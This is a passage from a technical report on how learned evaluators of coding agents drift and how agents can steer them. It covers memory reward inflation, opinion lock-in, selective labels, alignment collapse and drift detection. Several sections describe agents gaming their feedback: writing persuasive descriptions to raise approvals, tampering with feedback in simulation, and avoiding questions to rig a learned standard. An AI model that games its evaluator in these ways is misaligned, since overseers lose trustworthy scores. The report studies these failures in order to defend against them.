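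The crowdworkers were interpreting ambiguous quotations, and the groups that did not see GPT-4's proposals were not necessarily right, so some of the proposals may have been improvements. Developers who can run a test have better evidence for disagreeing with a score. But carelessness does not seem to explain the result, since workers who saw the proposals took no less time than the others and failed no more comprehension checks. Attitudes toward AI may matter more, as the emissions-data experiment in *Bias in the Loop* suggests.

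### Mistakes kept as precedents

An evaluator that looks up past cases can repeat a mistake without any retraining, as the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues suggested. A model's own earlier verdict can also mislead it. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compares estimates of the risk to intensive-care patients based on their current condition alone with estimates that also use the model's previous assessment. Across 4,444 later assessments, adding the previous one increased the error in 46.7% of cases and reduced it in 28.8%.

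*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store each task with their answer and a score for it, then look up similar tasks later. The agents grade their own answers because no correct answers are available during use. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, and the larger of two GPT-5.4 models marked 41%. Asadolahi and colleagues call the resulting problem the Echo Gap. Wrong answers get inflated scores, and the most inflated ones go on to have the most influence.

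A stored case can gain influence because the system retrieves it more often. Suppose the system picks cases with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the stored score and a lower T favors high scores more strongly. With T = 0.5 and a memory of 90 right answers scored 1 and 10 wrong answers scored 0, wrong answers make up about 1.5% of retrievals. If the wrong answers are also scored 1, they make up 10%.

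Many systems retrieve cases by similarity and ignore the score, so an inflated score cannot make a case turn up more often. The agent may still see the score and rely more on the case because of it. The case's influence then grows by the ratio of the agent's trust in a high-scoring case to its trust in a low-scoring one. If the score also affects retrieval, the two effects multiply.

Rescaling the scores cannot undo this, because any formula that uses only the score will treat a right answer and a wrong one alike if both have a score of 1. Telling them apart requires another check, one whose errors differ from those already in memory.

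To see why, let b be the error in a stored score and suppose a checker's error is βb plus unrelated noise. The number β is the extent to which the checker repeats the original mistake. Moving each stored score a fraction α of the way toward the checker's score leaves an error of

(1 − α(1 − β)) · b + α · noise.

If the noise is negligible and α is one half, a checker with β = 0 halves the error. One with β = 0.8 removes only a tenth of it, and one with β = 1 removes nothing, however many times it runs. Asadolahi and colleagues describe independence as a necessary condition for correction, but their formula supports a weaker claim. A checker with any β below 1 can help a little if the operator chooses α well, though one that repeats most of the original mistake is hardly worth running.

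Several checkers were tested on 300 factual answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. Before correction, the stored scores correlated at 0.22 with the truth.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the original errors | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Change in the stored scores' correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
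| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

Models from a different company did not help much, and neither did combining them. When all three GPT models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The checker that consulted outside evidence did far better, but it was also far more accurate, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of its advantage came from independence. The questions were also unusually hard. Only 15 of the 144 answers that Haiku had marked correct were right, and a panel of models would probably do better on questions they could answer.

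The more practical test used BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing a database query. An agent without a memory got 52.4% right, and one with a memory of its own graded attempts got 54.0%. A third version, which lowered the scores of suspicious attempts in its memory, got 56.9%. It treated an attempt as suspicious if the query crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that was not in the question, since such a name suggested that the agent had copied it from an old case. These signs missed many mistakes, but 90% of the attempts they picked out were wrong. The third version beat the uncorrected memory in both runs, by 1.9 and 3.9 percentage points.

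A memory containing many mistakes was therefore still slightly better than none, and a few simple checks more than doubled its benefit. This is good evidence that the inflated scores did harm, but the evidence that the harm compounds is weaker. Asadolahi and colleagues model a loop in which bad memories cause new errors, which then enter the memory. The model predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, close to the 42% they observed, while a version without the loop predicts 28%. But the 28% prediction assumes that the agent would err on 32% of questions if its memories were clean, and the agent with no memory erred on 47.6%. If the assumed error rate is raised to 47.6%, the same formula predicts 43% without any loop. The bad memories may have accumulated only because the questions were hard and the grader was lenient.

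A code evaluator could use the same kind of check before filing a verdict as a precedent. It might require that the change compiles and passes tests the agent did not write, and mark precedents without this evidence as unconfirmed.

### When a whole group shares the mistake

People also learn from evaluators, so if developers come to share an evaluator's mistaken view, asking more developers will not correct it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this can happen between a language model and its users. Each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random error, and tells the model what they believe. The model combines their beliefs and reports the result back. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinions, so they count the same measurements again and again.

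Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Each trip from the users to the model and back multiplies old certainty by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, old certainty fades and new measurements lead everyone to the true value. If it is above 1, old certainty grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes ever more certain of a value that reflects its earliest errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on the true value, though it may settle close to it.

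With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 on both sides are enough to cross the threshold. But if a company with 100 developers trains its evaluator on average approval, each developer gets only about a hundredth of the total weight. The factor is then roughly λ₂, so lock-in would require developers to trust the evaluator more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

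They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small GPT model, each playing a person with an opinion, consulted an "authority" that had only summarised the group's views. On all four political and social topics, the opinions gathered near one end of the range. The simulated people were all the same model, were told how far to trust the authority, and never received new evidence. The simulations therefore show that such a loop can produce agreement, but not whether facts would disrupt it.

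Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and GPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. A stricter analysis that followed individual heavy users found the same direction of change on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and say they are not certain what caused the drops. Less varied conversation is also very different from a shared false belief. Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in gives an evaluator's operator a reason to keep some reviewers who don't see the evaluator's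 scores, but the data do not show that lock-in across a whole workforce is likely.

### Assuming the worst about unseen items

Robust retraining, a method from Valdrighi and colleagues, deals with missing labels by training an evaluator to do tolerably well whatever those labels turn out to be. For each unlabeled item, the operator sets lower and upper bounds on the probability that the item is good. With no knowledge at all, the bounds are 0 and 1. An item's expected loss is linear in that probability, so the worst case is always at one of the bounds. The method trains on the actual labels where they exist and on a smoothed version of the worst case elsewhere. This pulls an item's score toward one half when nothing is known about it.

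In the example with familiar and unfamiliar items, robust retraining with the widest possible range gives θ = 0.105, however large B is. This is close to the correct value of 0, but the evaluator still estimates that unfamiliar items have a 47% chance of being good, so it narrowly rejects them all. The method limits how wrong the evaluator can become, but it doesn't supply the labels needed to correct it.

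Valdrighi and colleagues also bound the error. For a linear model with the usual yes-or-no loss, one round of robust retraining lands within

κ = (R/γ) · (average of u − l over all items, counting labelled items as 0)

of where retraining on every label would have landed. R is the greatest length of an item's list of features and γ is the curvature of the loss, as in the convergence theorem. If 40% of items lack labels and nothing is known about them, the average is 0.4. Narrowing their ranges to a width of 0.08 reduces it to 0.032. Over many rounds the errors accumulate, but only up to κ/(1 − η), where η is the factor by which full-label retraining shrinks its distance to the stable point each round. With η = 0.5, the final error is at most twice the error of the worst single round. The proof does not show that robust retraining settles down, only that it stays within this distance.

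We can narrow the ranges if similar items have similar chances of being good. Suppose the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between two items. If 70% of the accepted items at one point are good, then between 40% and 100% of the items two units away must be good.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of lending based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Every applicant's credit score, whether they were approved or rejected, rose or fell by an amount that depended partly on the lender's model. The lender saw repayments only for loans it had made. The average range for rejected applicants soon narrowed to about 0.1. Robust retraining performed almost as well as a lender who saw every outcome, and it came closer to that lender's model than any alternative did. Adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds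 made almost no difference to ordinary retraining, presumably because those rounds had left out much the same people.

The main experiment assumed that the lender knew the limit of 0.15. A lender cannot learn it from accepted applicants alone, because two populations could look identical above the cutoff and differ completely below it. Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random. The estimate was almost twice the true value, but the lender's average loss rose by only 0.001. The method would be harder to apply to code. Credit applicants in the simulation differed in a score and one other attribute, but for code changes there is no obvious measure of distance that guarantees close changes are similar in quality. Since the method needs labels for some randomly chosen cases anyway, the company may do better to train on those labels directly.

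### Random review

Suppose a hurried developer rejects 20 good changes in the first week because they use an unfamiliar testing library. A Beta(a, b) distribution can represent the evaluator's belief about what proportion of such changes deserve approval. Its average is a/(a + b), each good label adds 1 to a, and each bad label adds 1 to b. The evaluator starts from Beta(1, 1), where every proportion is equally likely, and the 20 mistaken labels move it to Beta(1, 21), which has an average of 4.5%. The agents keep producing 200 of these changes a week, all good, and the company returns them all unread.

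Twenty good labels would bring the average back to one half. The 21st would raise it to 22/43, just above the cutoff, and developers would start to see these changes again. Without review, the evaluator would never get these labels. If developers review a random 1% of returned changes, on average they see two of this kind a week and collect the 21 labels in about 11 weeks. At 5%, they see an average of ten a week and need about two weeks. Because the sample is random, the wait at 1% would usually be between 6 and 15 weeks.

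If the company returns 1,000 changes a week unread, reviewing 5% of them means 50 reviews a week. Correction depends on how many labels each kind of change receives, not on the percentage reviewed. At 5%, a kind that appears only five times a week would take 84 weeks to receive about 21 labels, so the company should review a larger share of the rare kinds. In the experiment by He and colleagues, letting through a random 5% of the runs that the gate would have cancelled improved its ranking only from 55.7% to 58.2%, well within the noise. But the gate was learning from fewer than 100 runs, so the 5% can have added no more than about four labels.

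The company can also let old labels fade. If each label loses a tenth of its weight every week, the wait at 1% falls from 11 weeks to 7. Fading alone is not enough, because it moves the belief back toward one half but never past it. It also weakens correct labels.

Reviewers should not see the score, because a low one may lead them to reject good changes. If they reject a quarter of the good changes they review, correcting the evaluator takes 41 reviews instead of 21. If they reject half, no number of reviews is enough, because at most half of the new labels are "good" and the 20 old mistakes keep the average below the cutoff.

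Mistakes at the top of the range are quicker to correct, if the company does not log silence as approval. Suppose 20 mistaken approvals produce Beta(21, 1), an average of 95%, for a kind of change that is always bad. Two bad labels lower the average to 21/24, or 87.5%, which is below the 0.90 needed to merge without review. Reviewing 1% of 200 such changes supplies those labels in about a week. But if the log counts the other 198 as approvals, the average rises toward 99%. Random review would then have to cover more than a tenth of these changes to bring the score below 0.90.

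### Weighting the reviewed items

When some items are more likely to be labelled than others, the labelled data no longer represent the work as a whole. Suppose developers review all 3,000 changes in the middle range, 5% of the 6,000 that merge and 5% of the 1,000 that are returned. They find 1,200 bad changes in the middle range, 15 among the 300 merged changes they review and 30 among the 50 returned ones. Of all the reviewed changes, 37% are bad, but this badly overstates the share of bad changes overall, because 3,000 of the 3,350 labels come from the middle range.

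Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each label by its chance of being collected. A label from the middle range counts once, and a label from a 5% sample counts 20 times. The estimate becomes 1,200 + 300 + 600 = 2,100 bad changes out of 10,000, or 21%. Training multiplies each item's loss by the same weight.

Weights matter most when a model has to compromise between kinds of item. In the example by Valdrighi and colleagues, reviewing 5% of the rejected items without weighting them would leave the evaluator at θ = 0.80. It would estimate that unfamiliar items have a 31% chance of being good and keep rejecting them. Weighting each reviewed item by 20 would return the evaluator to θ = 0, and it would accept them.

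Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because one hurried label on a merged change now counts as 20. In the figures above, the estimate of 300 bad merges has a standard error of about 75, and a 1% sample would raise that error to about 170. Weighting also cannot correct a wrong label, and it fails completely where the chance of a label is zero, which De-Arteaga and colleagues regard as common under selective labels. In the lending simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues included a method that needs these probabilities. A fixed cutoff makes the true probability zero for every rejected applicant, so they substituted the model's own score, and the method diverged. Random review avoids this problem because the company sets the probabilities and can keep them all above zero.

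### Reviewing without carrying out

It can be dangerous to let rejected items through so that the evaluator learns from them. A lender who accepts random applicants loses money on some of them, and an agent that runs random forbidden commands may delete a customer's files. This danger rules out the usual form of exploration for safety checks.

But a developer can review a rejected code change without merging it, by reading it and running its tests on an isolated copy of the software, and the company can record the resulting label. Reviewing changes that have already merged adds no danger either, and may catch a fault before it does harm. In much the same way, a person can assess a command that a permission classifier blocked by reading it in context or trying it on a copy of the files.

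Such a review can miss faults that appear only when the change is carried out, under real traffic or after months of use. A developer's reading is also still an approval, with the biases that approvals have. For the gate built by He and colleagues, reading would not be enough, because the only way to find out whether a run achieves anything is to do it. Where a trial on a copy is impossible and a mistake would be serious, the operator may have to accept that the evaluator will sometimes reject good work.

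Correcting a mistaken rejection also doesn't require fully trusting the item. In the testing library example, 21 good labels are enough to send such changes back to developers, who still decide on each one. The score does not pass 0.90 until the evaluator has received 189 good labels.

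## How judged agents shape the evaluator and how to limit it

Random review gives every kind of code change some chance of a label, but the agents still write the changes. Their habits affect what the evaluator learns even if the sample is fair and the developers answer carefully.

### Three degrees of steering

In the mildest case, an agent shapes the evaluator only by supplying most of its training data. If one agent writes 80% of the changes that developers review, the evaluator learns to tell that agent's good work from its bad work and learns much less about anyone else's. This happens even if the agent has no foresight and nobody trains it on the evaluator's scores.

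Steering becomes stronger when the company trains its agents on the evaluator's current scores. Training reinforces work that gets a high score by mistake as well as work that deserves one. The next week's log then contains many changes of the kinds the evaluator misjudges. This too requires no foresight, because each training step only raises the score that the current evaluator gives.

The strongest form of this influence arises when an agent gains from the scores of later evaluators that its work has helped retrain. An output can then benefit the agent by shifting the standard, even if it scores badly today. An agent that plans ahead could do this deliberately, but the company's selection process can also favour agents that do it without planning. Suppose the company retrains the evaluator 13 times each quarter, then compares several agents and keeps the one with the highest average score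 for the quarter. It will tend to keep an agent whose habits happened to shift the standard in their favour.

### Alignment collapse

Retraining an evaluator on an agent's latest work is supposed to remove the evaluator's blind spots, and over-optimisation shrank from round to round in experiments by Wolf and colleagues. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) explains how the same procedure can fail. The paper treats it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The agent is the leader because the evaluator is fitted to whatever the agent produces.

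Write ω for the agent's weights and θ, as before, for the evaluator's. J(ω, θ) is the average score that evaluator θ gives agent ω, minus a penalty for moving far from the agent's original version. Retraining on agent ω's work produces the evaluator θ*(ω), so after retraining the agent gets F(ω) = J(ω, θ*(ω)). The gradient of F, which is the direction of change in ω that raises F fastest, has two parts:

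∇F = ∂J/∂ω + (∂J/∂θ) · (dθ*/dω).

The first part, the only one standard training computes, raises the agent's score under the current evaluator. The second, the parameter-steering part, multiplies how much the agent's work affects the next evaluator by how much that evaluator affects the agent's score.

Gauthier and colleagues express the second part through influence functions, a tool from statistics. The influence of an example x is

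I(x) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x),

where ∇ℓ(x) is the slope of the evaluator's loss on x and H is the curvature of its loss on all the data. I(x) gives the direction and speed at which the evaluator's weights would move if x counted slightly more in training. An example that the evaluator predicts badly has a steep slope and moves the weights a lot, unless the other data hold them firmly in place.

A fully foresighted agent would then maximise an effective score,

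f(x) + g · I(x),

where g is the change in the evaluator's weights that would raise the agent's average score fastest. If the evaluator learns by squared error from a label U(x), then I(x) = −(f(x) − U(x)) H⁻¹ ∇f(x). An overrated output usually has a negative steering term, because its disappointing label will pull the agent's scores down at the next retraining. An underrated output usually has a positive one.

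An ordinary agent lacks this correction and moves toward work that the evaluator overrates. Retraining may correct the evaluator on that work, but by then the agent has moved to another area where the evaluator has little data. Gauthier and colleagues call this cycle alignment collapse. Their derivation assumes strong convexity, which is unrealistic, as does the classical convergence theorem.

### The linear toy case

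The simplest demonstration has an agent that outputs 50 numbers. True utility peaks at 10 when the first three numbers are each 2 and the rest are 0. The evaluator can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, so it cannot represent a peak, because increasing a number with a positive weight always raises the score. The agent also incurs a penalty that grows with the size of its numbers. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary agent increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers and its true utility fell, while an agent with a steering correction ended near the peak.

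A proof covers an idealised version in which the agent responds perfectly to each evaluator. In this version, the agent's best output is always proportional to the evaluator's weights. Retraining on that output adds a multiple of it to the weights, which changes their length but not their direction, so the evaluator never receives an example from any other direction.

With the toy's settings and starting weights of typical size, the best output in that direction has a true utility of about 6. The process goes past it and settles on an output with a true utility of about 3.9. The evaluator scores this output correctly, apart from a tiny effect of regularisation. An operator who tested the evaluator on the agent's current work would find no error, although much better work was possible.

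Gauthier and colleagues also tried a small neural network as the evaluator, for which they found two remedies that involve no foresight. Widening its two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated the collapse, as did training on the agent's full history. Keeping the latest 500 examples instead of only the latest one did not reliably help. Training on the full history, like the pooling in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, depends on old labels staying valid.

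### Foresighted policy optimisation

As a remedy, Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds the steering term to the agent's training. Computing this term exactly requires inverting an enormous matrix, so they offer two approximations.

The relaxed correction is −γ(f(x) − U(x))‖∇f(x)‖², where γ sets its strength. It takes only one extra gradient calculation per output, but it needs the true utility U. Writing k for γ‖∇f(x)‖² shows why this matters. The score plus the correction equals

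(1 − k) · f(x) + k · U(x).

The agent is therefore trained partly on the true utility. In the linear toy model, k is 1.2 at the peak, so the true utility outweighs the evaluator's score there. This agent would be expected to find the peak, so its success is weak evidence for foresight itself.

The lookahead correction uses the change in an output's score between the last two versions of the evaluator, so it doesn't need U. If retraining has just lowered the score, the old score was probably too high.

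The main experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one, with or without a correction. The evaluator was another small model, and only its last layer kept learning. A frozen copy of Llama supplied the "human" preferences, favouring answers that were more predictable to it word by word. After training, each model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the answers without labels showing which model had written them.

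| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version won clearly, but it used the frozen Llama's verdicts on all eight answers before choosing one, while ordinary training used only the verdict on the chosen answer, to update the evaluator. Those extra labels may account for much of the advantage. Some of the relaxed model's published answers are refusals, which can beat a confident falsehood without being informative.

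The lookahead version is the fairer test, and its lead is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each method was trained only once, so another run might change the order. The approximation worked fairly well, since its estimate of the evaluator's overconfidence had the right sign 93% of the time. All three models scored about 49% on a general-knowledge test, so neither correction noticeably harmed their other abilities.

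The experiment does not show that the ordinary model collapsed, because Gauthier and colleagues compared the trained models with one another but not with the original Llama. In addition, the training preferences measured predictability while the final test measured truthfulness, so a model could do better on one and worse on the other.

### Hiding the incentive instead

An older line of work recommends nearly the opposite. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study how a system's behaviour changes the data it receives. For instance, a recommender may make its users' tastes easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method would not lead a system to act on it. In their view, the incentive to change the data should stay hidden.

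"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two small "unit tests" for whether a learner gives up current performance to improve its later performance. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second is a mistake, but it makes the first number easier to predict next time. In the other, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its current reward by half a point and lowers its next one by a full point. An agent trained only on current reward should defect, so one that cooperates is giving up current reward for a higher reward later.

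Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners then often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The selection favoured learners that had improved their own future data, even though no individual learner had become more far-sighted. The coding company's quarterly comparison of agents could have the same effect.

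Selection was not the only cause. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any selection, even though it was also set to count only current reward. Its current action resembled its previous one, so it tended to cooperate when it was receiving the good results of earlier cooperation. Setting an agent to count only current reward therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

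In a simulated news service, showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and drove the audience toward a single type of user faster. The extra change appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests a more capable system may be more likely to find the incentive to change its audience.

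The proposed safeguard was context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it has made. It brought behaviour in the unit tests close to normal, though in one setting learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news service, possibly because all the learners pushed users in similar directions, so each benefited from changes the others had made.

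### When foresight rewards manipulation

Gauthier and colleagues want training to account for the agent's effect on the evaluator, while Krueger and colleagues want to exclude that effect. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about labels. In the alignment-collapse experiments, the labels came from a fixed source whose judgement the agent could not alter. In the news service, the system's choices changed the people whose clicks it was learning to predict.

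Suppose a very crude evaluator gives every code change the same score, the average label of last week's changes. An ordinary agent gains nothing by writing one change rather than another, but a foresighted agent does, because each good label raises next week's score for all its work. The foresighted agent's effective score reduces to f − (f − U) = U, so it tries directly to get good labels.

Suppose the agent can either add tests, which raise a change's merit from 0.5 to 0.7, or write a more persuasive description, which leaves the merit at 0.5 but raises developers' approval to 0.8. The foresighted agent adds the tests if the labels track merit, but improves the description if the labels are approvals. In the second case, it gains as much from an increase in bias as from the same increase in merit.

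The lookahead correction has a further problem when an evaluator is drifting, because it favours outputs whose scores have recently risen. In the earlier example of drift toward short changes, it would have given agents another reason each week to keep their changes short.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model in which an action can change both the world and how a person evaluates later actions. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it converts him, so each later one is worth +100. A system that adds up these values over two steps breaks even by converting him, and one that adds them up over three steps gains 100.

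They prove a broader version for a person with two possible states who cannot leave the second once in it. If the second state allows a higher long-run average reward than leaving the person alone, a system with a long enough horizon will move the person into that state. The proof does not establish whether the change is good for the person.

Short horizons can also cause harm. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that counts only the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every harmful incentive, which is why advice to shorten horizons and advice to lengthen them can both be right in particular cases.

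It is harder to decide whose judgement should count after people change. If the company uses its developers' approvals from March, it may lock in opinions that they later had good reason to abandon. If it uses their approvals from September, it rewards agents for whatever changed the developers in between. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules and found a serious weakness in each. Under the most cautious rule, a system's behaviour is acceptable only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In some examples, this leaves inaction as the only acceptable option. They also warn that periodic retraining may not undo lock-in, because a person who has already been influenced may ask for more of the same behaviour.

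*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting what a system may do to pursue its estimate of a person's well-being, rather than searching for the right reward. The limits include how far the system may shift that person's preferences or beliefs. Applying such a limit to code review would require measuring how the agents had changed the developers, which approval rates alone cannot do.

An agent can also influence a standard by preventing it from becoming clearer. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent that could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It could first ask a parent which career to value. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it counted the money at half its value and expected a total of 4.9, but it earned −0.1 by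 the correct standard. This is a good reason for the company, rather than its agents, to choose which changes developers review.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if an agent's actions can push the expected result in a particular direction. They think any process that people can modify during use is almost certainly riggable, which would include every evaluator discussed here. To prevent this, they propose learning the standard that would have emerged if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The company could approximate this by training the evaluator on reviews of a fixed reference agent's work. Its current agents would then have little influence on the labels, but the evaluator would learn nothing about the new kinds of work they produce.

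### Capping an agent's share

Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Krueger and colleagues tested a cap on how much training data one agent may supply, so the case for a cap rests on a calculation. Suppose one agent's descriptions raise approvals by 0.2 without raising merit, and the evaluator cannot tell which agent wrote a change. If this agent supplies 80% of the data on one kind of change, the next evaluator overrates that kind by 0.16. With a feedback strength of 0.6, the error eventually reaches 0.16/(1 − 0.6) = 0.40. If the agent's share is capped at 20%, the error reaches 0.10.

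The company can enforce the cap by weighting labels instead of discarding them. If 3,200 of the 4,000 weekly reviews concern one agent, giving each of those a weight of 1/16 reduces that agent's share of the total weight to 20%. Weighting adds noise, because the weighted data are only about as informative as 1,230 equally weighted reviews.

Ten agents built on the same model may share habits, so the cap should apply to the model family rather than to each agent. Even then, the cap does little if the evaluator can recognise an agent's work. A flexible evaluator learns a separate average for changes that contain a stock phrase, and reducing the weight of all those changes equally leaves that average unchanged. The cap therefore works best if the company also removes the agent's name and its description from what the evaluator reads.

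Data from several model families would also help with blind spots. In the idealised toy case, the evaluator's weights kept the same direction only because every example lay along it. Outputs from a differently trained agent would have changed that direction, although a linear evaluator still could not have represented the peak.

### A separate evaluator

The company could keep a second evaluator and never train its agents on that evaluator's scores. The Llama experiment used Qwen this way, but only as a final test, so it does not show that a second evaluator would limit steering in a running system. A second evaluator should at least reveal when agents are exploiting weaknesses that only the first one has. To do that, it needs labels from another source, such as later failures or reviews by developers who see neither scores nor descriptions, because evaluators that learn from the same approvals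 can drift together.

Choosing agents by the second evaluator's scores would also put optimisation pressure on it, as population-based training did in the unit tests. If the company picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good agents, that agent's score will on average be too high by about 1.5 times the typical size of the evaluator's errors. One such choice does far less harm than thousands of training steps, but choosing every week would gradually favour agents whose scores are raised by the second evaluator's mistakes.

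Isolating an evaluator from the agents it judges can also limit how much it improves. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model's last layer on the model's own verdicts helped only a little, while adding information from the agent to each update helped more. That information could also give an agent another way to influence its evaluator, so using it is safer in the evaluator that trains agents than in the one that checks them.

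### Slower updates

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) proves that the relative speed of updates can decide who leads when people adapt to a model that judges them. If the model changes more slowly than people do, they settle on the best response to its current version. If it changes faster, they gain by anticipating its reaction. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, have logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would respond to the shortage by raising fares.

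Slow updates should therefore reduce the reward for steering the evaluator. The company could update the evaluator only between periods of agent training, and avoid choosing agents by scores that combine several evaluator versions. The agents would then have little to gain from influencing the next version, though they would have longer to exploit the current one.

Zrnic and colleagues support their theory with simulations. They also prove that slower updates are not always better, because for one common type of classifier, both sides do better when the people lead and the model follows quickly. That result assumes that people can change how they appear to the model but not the correct labels. Foresight is useful in the alignment-collapse analysis under the same condition, which does not hold when an agent can influence approvals. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) sets up offline, periodic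 and online training for a language model with nine billion parameters. A similar comparison using approvals that the agent can influence would test delayed updates more directly.

### Asking about work the agent did not carry out

Decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separates the action an agent takes from the action a person judges. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out the first and asks for approval of the second. Training uses only the feedback on the second action.

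Suppose an agent's action makes developers more generous, raising every approval that day by 0.1. Ordinary training would credit the extra 0.1 to the action that caused it. Decoupling credits it to the action the developers were judging, which was chosen independently of the one that caused the increase, so the extra approval favours no action on average. Uesato and colleagues prove this for any influence that changes all answers by the same amount. In their experiments in a simulated 3D world, standard agents learned to tamper with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed their task well.

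A coding agent could write two solutions to the same problem, one for developers to rate and one to go through the usual checks. The proof does not cover a persuasive description attached to the rated solution, because the description raises approval of that solution alone. To limit this influence, the company would have to remove the description or have developers judge the code by tests the agent did not write.

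## How to detect that the standard has moved and find the cause

Capping an agent's share of the data, removing descriptions and slowing updates all make the evaluator's standard harder to move, but the company still needs to check whether it has moved. This requires a fixed point of comparison and a test that separates a real change from chance variation. If the test finds a real change, the company then has to work out whether the evaluator, the developers or the work has changed, because each needs a different fix.

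### Kinds of change

The inputs to an evaluator can change, and so can the correct labels for those inputs. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) call a change in the inputs alone virtual drift and a change in the relation between inputs and labels real drift. They use "concept drift" for both, but this report has so far used it only for real drift. Agents that begin writing in a new programming language cause virtual drift, while the abandoned encryption library was a case of real drift.

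Many detectors check only inputs, because that requires no labels. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues point out in *Time to Retrain?* (2024) that such detectors cannot reliably detect concept drift while the inputs stay the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports this kind of drift in generated data, where a change in the labels lowered accuracy without changing the distribution of inputs.

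Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. A security team causes a sudden change when it bans a library. A change is gradual if the company's teams adopt a new testing rule one after another, with old and new standards in use side by side. An incremental change passes through intermediate stages, as when the acceptable length of a function shrinks a little each month. An operator who compares only December with November could mistake a recurring change, such as stricter review before every holiday season, for a lasting shift. The evaluator's drift toward short code changes is incremental and hard to notice because each week's step is smaller than the ordinary variation between weeks.

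The standard may move because of changes outside the model or because of the model's own influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that model-induced change can affect either the inputs or their relation to the labels. Retraining is a sensible response to outside change, but *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) argues that when a model causes the change, each update is likely to cause more.

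All these terms were made for a fixed model in a changing world, but a learning evaluator changes too, so a rise in error could come from either. An anchor set removes that ambiguity. It is a fixed, privately held set of items with carefully made labels, which engineers use to measure the evaluator and never to train it. Because the items and labels don't change, a rise in error on them can come only from the evaluator, apart from noise. As with a second evaluator, the labels should come from people who see neither scores nor descriptions.

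### Why agreement with fresh approvals misleads

Agreement with this week's approvals is the most convenient measure of an evaluator, but it can stay high throughout a long drift. Suppose 30 of the company's 300 anchor items are short changes without tests, all of which the experts rejected. The evaluator and the developers also reject such changes in March, but both accept them by September. They agree completely on these changes in both months, yet the evaluator's accuracy on the anchor set has fallen by ten percentage points.

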